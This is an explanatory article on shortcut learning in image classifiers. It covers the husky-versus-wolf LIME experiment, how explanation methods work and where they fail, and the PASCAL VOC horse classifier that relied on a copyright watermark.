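# Why image classifiers mistake dogs for wolves, and what such errors mean for self-driving cars

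## How an image classifier decides, and three ways it goes wrong

An image classifier is a program that scores each label on a fixed list against a picture and returns one of them. Engineers train it with thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing rules for telling a wolf from a dog. A training procedure adjusts the program until its answers agree with the labels. Because the procedure checks only the answers, a classifier can get them right by relying on something in the pictures other than the animal, and then go wrong when that feature is missing. The best-known example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture.

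Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from across the field. One classifier did well on cows in grassy landscapes but failed on cows elsewhere. A program for finding pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and predicted pneumonia reasonably well by combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Other researchers write of spurious correlations, confounders or "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioners' faces. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats these as names for one underlying problem.

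Self-driving cars run related programs on their camera images. Whether an error like the one with the snow could make a car mislabel a pram or a pedestrian depends on how these programs assign labels and which of several different problems caused the error.

### From picture to label

Image classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, from snakes to computer keyboards. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation pictures and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the pictures contained objects from more than one class. The original label often reflects the search query that found the picture, regardless of what else is in it.

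A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. A neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, turns that grid into a shorter list of numbers called features. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last list of features has 2,048 entries. Nobody decides in advance what each entry stands for. One might be larger when the picture shows pointed ears, and another when the ground is white.

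The program then uses the features to compute a score for each class. Every class has its own weight for every feature. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) break this sum into its parts to find out which features drive a given label. A background can count for as much as an animal because the sum doesn't distinguish features that came from the wolf from those that came from the ground.

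A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the scores were 2 for wolf, 1 for husky and 0 for fox, the share for wolf would be e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. Husky would get 0.24 and fox 0.09. The program returns the label with the highest share, here "wolf". Because the shares of these three labels always add up to 1, the program would also label a picture of a teapot as a wolf, a husky or a fox.

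During training, the program compares these shares with the correct label. It usually measures the error by the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the share given to the correct class. The loss is 0.41 if the animal is a wolf and 1.41 if it is a husky. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the size of the correction each score needs, which is the share it received minus the share it should have had. For a picture of a wolf, that gives 0.67 − 1 = −0.33 for "wolf", +0.24 for "husky" and +0.09 for "fox", so the procedure adjusts the network's numbers slightly to raise the wolf score and lower the other two. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. The corrections shrink toward zero as the correct class's share approaches 1.

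### What the held-out test can and cannot show

Before training, engineers shuffle their pictures and set some aside. After training, they run the classifier on the held-out pictures and count the right answers. This test is good at catching a program that has merely memorised its training pictures, because such a program will do badly on new ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the result as a kind of contract that covers only average performance on future pictures from the same source. Shuffling also ensures that any accidental pattern in the training pictures appears in the test pictures too.

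Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules would have solved the original task: position, shape, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three give the same answers on held-out pictures from the same source, so testing on those pictures could not show which rule the network had learned.

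Suppose a hypothetical classifier is trained on 1,000 pictures, half of wolves and half of huskies. In 95% of them, the wolf stands on snow or the husky on bare ground, so snow alone predicts the correct label. Body shape, as far as the network can extract it, predicts the correct label in 85%, since some animals are half hidden or face the camera. If the classifier is then used where snow lies under both animals equally often, snow predicts the correct label in only 50% of pictures, while shape still does so in 85%.

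| Rule | Training pictures | Held-out test, same source | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wolf if there is snow" | 95% | about 95% | 50% |
| "Wolf if it has a wolf's shape" | 85% | about 85% | 85% |

The snow rule scores clearly higher than the shape rule on the test, so anyone choosing by test score would pick it. In use, the snow rule does no better than a coin toss, while the shape rule stays as accurate as it was on the test.

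Combining the two cues would not help here. If their errors are independent, the best way to combine two yes-or-no cues of these strengths is to follow the snow cue whenever they conflict. They conflict in 18.5% of the training pictures, and the snow cue is correct in 77% of those. In use, they conflict in half of all pictures, and the snow cue is correct in 15% of those.

A test of 1,000 pictures would include about 50 that show a dog on snow or a wolf without it, and the snow rule gets every one of them wrong. The average accuracy doesn't reveal this pattern. To find it, somebody has to sort the test pictures by background, which requires already suspecting that snow matters.

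In this example the shortcut gets the higher test score, but often different rules score about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random starting point. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so by that measure the networks were interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Pairs of networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test pictures and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, a test set that deliberately varies background, rotation and viewpoint. These results don't prove that the networks had learned 50 different shortcuts (pixelation is not one), but they show how differently networks with nearly the same test score can behave. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really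 Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) had already reported this problem in two classifiers with excellent test scores, only one of which relied on the horse to recognise a horse.

### Why training settles on the easy feature

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. When a network learns such a rule, this is called shortcut learning. Unlike a memorised rule, a shortcut passes the held-out test. It fails later because of a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the system receives in use.

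Wolves and snow can often appear together in a collection of pictures, and that statistical link is a spurious correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls it a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since water birds really do spend more time on water. Others come from the way people gathered the data, as when only the pictures of water birds carry a photographer's signature. The proper evidence also depends on the task. For a program meant to recognise habitats, it would be the water rather than the bird.

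Nothing in the training procedure requires a network to learn shape, so the features it relies on depend largely on which useful ones it learns first. Geirhos and colleagues borrow the phrase "Principle of Least Effort" from linguistics and give the loss as one reason, since cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. The arithmetic of the corrections fits this explanation. A feature that is easy to extract starts lowering the loss early. Once it has brought the correct label's share close to 1 on most pictures, the corrections on those pictures are close to zero, and little remains to make the network learn body shape, which takes longer.

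Experiments support this, sometimes in an extreme form. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes datasets in which every feature predicted the label equally well. The networks used only the simplest feature, and changing the others did not affect their predictions.

In the invented example, snow was also the more reliable cue, but networks can favour a feature because it is easy to extract, even when another predicts the label better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. In one experiment, each picture held a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave a clue to the label. When the circle was much larger, a ResNet-18 relied on it more than a statistically optimal rule would, even where the square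 was the better guide. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than animals do, which may be part of why networks favour them. In pictures of land birds and water birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds shown in the "wrong" habitat. The researchers also proved that, in simplified two-layer networks, a purely linear network lacks the bias and adding a common nonlinear step introduces it.

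More data does not reliably fix the problem. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear when a dataset grows. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose that, with more data, a network switches from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when the gain in prediction outweighs the added complexity. Real networks behaved this way on their partly artificial benchmark.

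### Three kinds of error

One source of wrong labels is the shortcut, where a classifier responds to something that accompanied the label in training. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in about 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%. Several classifiers then labelled pictures of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". The researchers note that such a fault does not necessarily lower the test score.

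Confusing classes that look alike is a different kind of error. A classifier that calls a French horn a cornet has responded to the instrument but missed a fine distinction that an untrained person might also miss.

Classifiers also make mistakes on objects that were rare or absent in training. ImageNet has no class for chinchillas, so a classifier trained on it labeled a picture of one "hamster". However closely it attended to the animal, it could not have answered correctly, because "chinchilla" was not one of its possible labels. The same kind of error can occur when a common object appears in an unusual form.

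All three kinds of error occur on ordinary pictures. Adversarial examples, by contrast, are pictures that someone has altered, often invisibly, to make a classifier fail.

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a very accurate classifier made on part of ImageNet. In 298 cases the answer was correct or debatable, or the original label was wrong. Of the 378 real mistakes, 64.0% were confusions between similar classes and 13.8% came from spurious correlations. Another 14.3% involved objects that resembled a class on the classifier's list but were not on it, and 7.9% involved untypical examples, so rare or absent objects accounted for about 22%. These categories overlap, since an unlisted animal such as a chinchilla can also look like a listed one such as a hamster.

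How common each type of error is depends on what the image shows. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) used a program to sort the errors of 962 classifiers. Confusion between similar classes explained up to 88% of the errors on living things and up to 50% on man-made objects. Spurious correlations explained up to 15% of the best classifiers' errors on man-made objects.

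The shortcut figures in both sets need some care. Of the 52 mistakes that the human panel put down to spurious correlation, the automatic method agreed on only seven, so it is evidently hard to recognise a shortcut from one wrong answer. ImageNet's test pictures also come from much the same source as its training pictures, so most shortcuts still work there. The 14% share was therefore measured under the conditions that suit shortcuts best, and it could be a good deal larger after a distribution shift.

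### Classifiers and object detectors

A car has to deal with several road users at once and locate each of them, so a single label per picture is of little use. It needs an object detector, a program that finds the objects in a scene and gives each a position and a label. Under the rules of the yearly ImageNet competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a classification program lists the kinds of object in a picture, while a detection program must also draw a box around every instance of each kind.

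*OverFeat* (2013), which describes an early system for both classification and detection, ranks detection as the harder task. A picture may contain any number of objects, including none, and the scoring penalises false detections. So a detector can miss an object altogether or report one where there is nothing, errors a classifier cannot make because it always returns a label. Both errors lower average precision, the usual score for detectors.

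For a self-driving car, a wrong label and a missed object have very different consequences. If the detector labels a pram "bicycle", the car still has an obstacle and its position to work with, though it may predict the pram's movement badly. If the detector misses the pram, the car can pick it up only with another sensor or in a later frame. The three kinds of classifier error also occur in detectors. *OverFeat* used one set of learned features for both classification and detection, so a shortcut in those features could affect both. A detector of this type must also learn what background looks like, and it can mistake an object of a kind missing from its training data for background.

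## The husky-versus-wolf experiment of 2016

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the image. Their paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions of any classifier. They built the flawed classifier to test whether such explanations help people notice when a classifier relies on the wrong thing.

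### Twenty hand-picked photographs

The researchers chose 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, which made snow a perfect predictor of the label.

The researchers ran the pictures through Inception, a network Google had already trained to recognise objects, and used the output of its first max-pooling layer as features. A max-pooling layer keeps only the strongest response in each small area of the picture. This one is near the start of the network, where features mostly reflect edges and patches of colour at particular places. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these features into a probability of "wolf".

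The classifier probably relied on snow partly because it used features from an early layer of the network, and later layers carry more information about which animal is in the picture. Twenty pictures are also too few to exclude many simple rules that happen to fit them.

On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position. Its response to light backgrounds suggests that it had learned to detect brightness in the lower part of the picture, an even cruder cue than snow. Ribeiro and colleagues give no accuracy figure for these pictures.

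### What 27 students noticed

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The researchers wanted people who already knew what a spurious correlation was. Each student saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky on snow, labelled "wolf".

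The students answered three questions: whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanation maps, which mark the regions that drove each prediction, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

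| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Almost half the students had thought of snow before seeing the maps, though all of them had speculated about other patterns too. This is less surprising given that the only two errors were on the only two pictures that broke the snow pattern. After seeing the maps, the students were much more certain.

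Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the sample was small. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures again without maps, so some of the change could come from looking longer or from hearing the same question twice, though a jump from 12 to 25 seems large for that alone. No student saw a sound classifier with its maps, so we can't tell from the study how often maps would make people distrust one.

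### How LIME produces an explanation

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is local because it explains one prediction at a time, and model-agnostic because it needs only the classifier's outputs and never looks inside. For a picture, it works like this:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels.
2. Make many altered copies and hide a random selection of patches in each. Ribeiro and colleagues painted the hidden patches grey.
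3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for the label in question.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the score from the list of visible patches, with one number per patch and a limit on how many patches it may use.

The patches with the largest positive numbers form the explanation. Formally, the explanation ξ(x) of a picture x is the formula g, from a family G of simple formulas, that minimises

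L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier's score, L measures how badly g imitates f near the picture, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The mismatch is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the altered copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this sum, z is an altered copy and z′ is its list of ones and zeros, one for each visible patch and zero for each hidden one. The weighting kernel is

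πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance between the copy and the original. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as more of the picture disappears. The penalty Ω is infinite for any formula that uses more than K patches and zero otherwise. Solving this exactly is impractical, so the researchers first picked K patches with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fitted the weights of those patches by least squares. Explaining one prediction of Inception took about ten minutes in 2016.

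*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the published software, which differs in some details. By default, the software makes 1,000 copies, hides each patch with a probability of one half, and fills each hidden patch with its average colour instead of grey. It uses ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights a little without limiting their number. It calculates distance as D = 1 − √(share of patches still visible), and its default width corresponds to σ² = 0.125.

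Suppose a hypothetical picture of a husky on snow has only three patches: snow, face and trees. The classifier gives the whole picture a wolf score of 0.90. With one patch hidden, D = 1 − √(2/3) = 0.184, so the weight is exp(−0.184² / 0.125) = 0.76. There are eight possible copies:

| Hidden patches | Wolf score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| snow | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| face | 0.95 | 0.76 |
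| trees | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| snow and face | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| snow and trees | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| face and trees | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| all three | 0.20 | 0.0003 |

If each copy occurs once and we leave out the penalty, the best-fitting formula is

wolf score ≈ 0.17 + 0.74 · snow − 0.06 · face + 0.05 · trees

where each word stands for 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The map would highlight the snow. The husky's face gets a slightly negative number, because hiding it raises the wolf score.

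Such an explanation can also help distinguish a shortcut from a confusion between similar classes. Inception labelled one picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", with a score of 0.32 against 0.24 for the correct label. The patches LIME highlighted included the fretboard, which both instruments have. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that seeing this should increase a user's trust in the network even though its answer was wrong.

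### How the story changed in the retelling

In his TEDxDirigo talk, *The real reason to be afraid of Artificial Intelligence*, Peter Haas showed the misclassified husky as a warning. He said the researchers wondered why the dog had been classified as a wolf, rewrote the algorithm to explain itself, and only then discovered the role of the snow. Before that, he said, they had "no idea this was happening". The paper contradicts him, stating "We trained this bad classifier intentionally". The researchers did not rewrite the classifier either, since LIME only sends it altered pictures and records its outputs.

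Haas then turned to vehicles. He asked whether people would want the public to be able to inspect the algorithm in a self-driving truck that has to distinguish a shopping cart from a baby carriage, as the other program had to distinguish a dog from a wolf. The question was rhetorical, and he described no truck that had made this mistake. The husky experiment is weak support for his concern, because a logistic regression trained on 20 misleading pictures is little guide to how a detector trained on large amounts of driving data would behave. Whether a detector can learn from such data to distinguish carts from carriages should be checked in the data themselves.

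He mainly demanded transparency and accountability, and the fact that the flaw was planted weakens that demand less. Near the end of the talk, he praised the dog-and-wolf case as an example of a transparent system that people could spot-check, which is fairly close to what the study tested.

Haas was associate director of the Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative at Brown University. One online transcript of his talk, *The Real Reason to be Afraid of Artificial Intelligence*, confuses him with a different Haas, a professor of political science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The initiative's notice, *Peter Haas spoke at TEDxDirigo*, confirms that the Haas from Brown gave the talk.

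The misunderstanding may not have started with him. The University of California, Irvine, where Singh later taught, published an account of a lecture in which he told the story himself. In it, one of his students built a wolf-and-dog classifier in a few hours, and it "seemed to work—at first". Singh then showed that it had only learned to recognise snow. The account doesn't mention that anyone had chosen the pictures to produce this result, so a reader would naturally take it for an accidental discovery. Both versions could be true, since a student may well have trained the classifier in a few hours on pictures picked to mislead it. The account also reports that explanations raised people's accuracy at predicting a model's behaviour from about 60% to over 90%. Those figures come from a different experiment with crowd workers, not the one with the 27 students.

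Researchers have simplified the story as well. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an Inception-V3 model's reliance on snow, although the part that learned to use snow was the logistic regression on top of that model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists "wolf because of snow" among popular examples of spurious correlations in common datasets, alongside a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a shortcut that, unlike the snow, nobody had planted.

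### What a planted flaw can and cannot show

Ribeiro and colleagues made a sensible choice in planting the flaw, because knowing what the classifier relied on let them check whether the students found it. Most later tests of explanation methods plant shortcuts for the same reason.

The experiment supports the claim that people with some training in machine learning can use explanation maps to identify a visible shortcut that researchers planted. It doesn't show how often shortcuts occur. That requires counting errors in classifiers that weren't deliberately flawed, as Vasudevan and colleagues did in their review of ImageNet mistakes. The experiment also doesn't show that classifiers usually confuse huskies with wolves because of snow. A normally trained classifier might confuse the two animals simply because they look alike.

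The same paper does describe an accidental shortcut, in a text classifier. The classifier was trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject, and the classifier's accuracy on these was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). When crowd workers compared explanations of the two classifiers side by side, most picked the one that did better on the web pages. This experiment is rarely retold, but it is arguably better evidence for the usefulness of LIME than the husky picture.

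### How much the settings matter

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers simple enough that the important words were known, and it recovered more than 90% of them. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the numbers LIME assigns to an image's patches settle around fixed values when it uses enough altered copies of the image. For very simple shape detectors, these values make sense, and runs with 1,000 copies came close to them.

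The proof has limited practical use, though. The number of copies it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and, at the default kernel width, includes a factor of e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. Real runs may settle much sooner than this worst case, but the proof doesn't give users a way to decide when to stop.

The most common criticism of LIME is that repeated runs give different explanations, according to *Green LIME* (2025), which counts over 1,000 articles that mention the method in their title, abstract or keywords. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained the same picture twice with different random numbers. Even with 16,384 copies, the similarity of the two explanations was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the kernel, which sets the weight of each copy. In their version, with 20 patches, a copy with one hidden patch gets a weight of about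 10⁻⁷ and a copy with half its patches hidden about 10⁻⁷⁰, so almost none of the copies contribute anything.

That diagnosis depends on the distance measure. Tan and colleagues count the hidden patches, but Garreau and Mardaoui describe the default as cosine distance, which gives a copy with half its patches hidden a weight of 0.50. The problem may therefore be much milder for most people who use the software. *Green LIME* treats the right kernel width as an open question, and there is no obvious way to choose it when nobody knows in advance how the classifier behaves.

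Van Busschbach (2023) re-created the husky experiment on a small scale in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University. Van Busschbach trained a logistic regression on ten wolf pictures with snow in the lower half and ten husky pictures without. The classifier used raw pixels instead of Inception features and got seven of ten test pictures right. For a wolf on snow and a husky on snow, the explanations mostly marked white areas, as in the original experiment. Using different random numbers or painting hidden patches black instead of grey changed the marked patches slightly, but the explanations still pointed to snow. The thesis is imperfect evidence about LIME, however, because its description suggests that copies further from the original picture received more weight, which is the reverse of LIME's rule.

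The colour used to hide patches can determine whether LIME identifies snow as important. By default, the software fills a hidden patch with its average colour, so white snow stays white. The classifier can still use it as a cue, so its score hardly changes and LIME gives the patch a number near zero. Garreau and Mardaoui show with their formulas that an important patch can look unimportant when its replacement resembles it. The original experiment used grey patches, which do hide the snow. A user who repeated it with the default setting might not discover that the classifier relied on snow.

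In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight replacement colours on a picture of a sticking plaster, and LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important patch with any of them. It did with their own variant, which uses a generative program to fill each gap with plausible content. On a standard measure of how far altered pictures depart from real ones, the variant scored 6.7, compared with 30.5 for ordinary LIME. When a mask left the edges of some rose hips visible, however, the program painted the rose hips back in, so the researchers had to enlarge the masks. Snow could also be a problem for this approach, since the most plausible filling for a gap in a snowfield is more snow.

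The division into patches also affects the result. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that automatic division works badly on noisy pictures and partly hidden objects, and proposes letting the user outline the object. Garreau and Mardaoui found that if a detector responds only when a whole shape is visible, and that shape is spread over several patches, each patch gets a small number, about 1/16 for five patches. A compact cue in one patch can therefore stand out on the map more than an animal's outline, even if the classifier needs both equally.

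Some cues cannot be shown by any arrangement of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", where the cue is the colour of the whole picture. Van Busschbach ran into a related problem with a picture of a husky on bare ground, in which every patch scored exactly zero. The classifier had answered "husky" because there was no snow, and hiding parts of the picture could not add any. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the same difficulty with Grad-CAM, another method, which computes its maps from a network's internal features. In its example, a classifier had learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training pictures. A map of a misclassified test picture without the patch could not reveal this, but tracing the prediction back to the training pictures did.

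### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The students in 2016 had an easy task in one respect, because snow is plainly visible and obviously a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations still help when the user doesn't know what shortcut the classifier might be using.

The researchers planted three signals in training pictures of hand and knee X-rays and dog breeds: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on a signal, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class linked to that signal. If more than 85% switched, they counted the model as relying on the signal, and if fewer than 10% did, they counted it as normal. They then tested four kinds of map based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel, as well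 as a method that checks for concepts chosen by the user and one that ranks training pictures by their influence.

When the researchers knew what to look for, the maps highlighted the tag. On a similarity scale where anything above 0.75 is high, maps of the dog photographs scored 0.71 to 0.88 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. But for normal models, which ignored the tag, maps of tagged pictures scored 0.73 to 0.81 against the same ideal. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have had little basis for telling a bad model from a good one. None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background.

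Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who hadn't heard about possible shortcuts gave the flawed classifier a median of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation the researchers tested. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations led people to reject it. That seems fair, though the drop from 4 to 3 suggests the explanations were of some use. Among participants who knew about the possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 only for those who used the concept method.

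Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores are hard to interpret, because even pure noise scored 0.965 in their own toy example. They replaced the human reader with a program trained to decide, from an explanation alone, whether the model relied on a shortcut. With gradient-based maps, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on many pictures that did not contain the shortcut, where a person could see nothing suspicious in the map.

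So the maps contain more information than people can read from them, but this may not help detect a shortcut that nobody suspects. The program learned from the maps of 70 models with a given shortcut and 70 without it, and someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is has no such set of maps to train a program on.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the worry about false alarms. The researchers trained classifiers on pictures of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. In one version the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another on half of each, and in a third on none. The watermark was a useful cue only in the first version, and those classifiers got worse when the link between watermark and label was removed. Yet all five methods tested gave the watermarked area of a test picture roughly twice the average importance,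 whichever version the classifier had been trained on. Whether the watermark had been useful or useless in training explained at most 3% of the variation. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detecting filter that uses no information about the classifier.

Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Clark and colleagues tested LIME, which may do better on false alarms. Its numbers come from actual changes in the classifier's answers, so a watermark that the classifier ignores should get a number near zero. *Hide and Seek*, an October 2026 paper, lends some support to the strategy of hiding parts of a picture. It describes a method that hides whole concepts instead of patches. The researchers raised the share of training pictures with a planted shortcut in eleven steps, from 0% to 100%. As the classifiers came to depend on the shortcut, the importance that the method gave to the real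 concepts followed the change closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two sets of pictures. This shows that the method can detect when a classifier relies less on the proper evidence, but not that it can identify what the classifier uses instead.

Researchers have made some progress on naming shortcuts in work with sound recordings. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a pipeline that looks for recurring concepts in the explanations of many clips. The researchers planted five spurious correlations, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The pipeline clearly named three of those four, but described the fourth, wind, only as "a continuous sound". It raised no false alarms for classifiers that had not learned a shortcut. These numbers are small, and the result may not carry over to images.

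For pictures, Delzer and Bender tested a tool that groups large numbers of explanation maps, so that a person can look for suspicious patterns without naming one beforehand. It worked poorly when features were complex or when very few pictures broke the link between shortcut and label, and the husky training set had no such pictures.

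## The horse recognised by a watermark

Unlike the snow in the husky experiment, the shortcut in PASCAL VOC 2007 was an accident. This collection of 9,963 photographs long served as a standard test for classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a source tag, which is copyright text, at the bottom. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a classifier with an excellent score on horses relied heavily on this tag.

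### Text in the corner

The researchers compared two classifiers that score a picture separately for each of 20 kinds of object. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of the picture with a fixed procedure and learns only the final weights from the labels. The other was a neural network that had been trained on ImageNet before the researchers adapted it to PASCAL VOC. On horses, the two had similar average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45 and the neural network 81.60, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all 20 classes, the neural network was clearly better, at 72.12 against 59.99.

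To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. Instead of hiding patches as LIME does, this method starts from the score and passes it back through the classifier, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the share of the score held by unit j in the later layer, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit holds 8 points and got three quarters of its input from one unit and a quarter from another, those two units receive 6 and 2 points. The pixel values therefore add up to the original score.

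On one horse picture, the neural network's map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector map marked the lower left corner, where the tag was. When the researchers removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. These edits are better evidence than the maps that the classifier relied on the tag, because only the tag changed.

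Most horse pictures have no watermark, but many come from riding competitions, and in those the classifier relied on the hurdles to recognise the horse. It recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture. A person blocking the view of the water lowered the score for "boat", and the classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the neural network mostly avoided this. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate features for eight areas of the picture, so it can easily detect a tag that always sits in the same corner. PASCAL VOC is also small and not very varied, whereas the neural network had already learned from the much larger ImageNet.

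They called such classifiers "Clever Hans predictors", after the horse that took his cues from people's faces. According to heise online's *Smart Hans effect*, Hans was supposed to be doing arithmetic and gave his answers by scraping a hoof. His answers were right, so more sums of the same kind would not have exposed him. He was exposed because he failed when he could not see the questioner's face, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. Removing the tag from a horse picture tests a classifier in the same way.

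### Sorting the maps into groups

Checking maps one at a time is slow, and a rare strategy is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps for a whole dataset into groups:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 values.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
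4. Work out from these links how many groups there are and which maps belong to each.
5. Have a person look at the groups.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W, where W records which maps are linked and D records how many links each map has. This matrix has one eigenvalue of exactly zero for every group that has no links to the rest. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero, and the number of eigenvalues before a sudden jump in size gives the number of groups.

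SpRAy found four ways the Fisher vector classifier recognised a horse. One group of maps marked the horse and rider, another marked the hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the photographs themselves, it showed only one group, so the photographs alone would not have revealed the tag.

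SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network. This network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. This usually produced a smooth blue strip in pictures of aeroplanes, and the network had learned to treat the strip as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already checked maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

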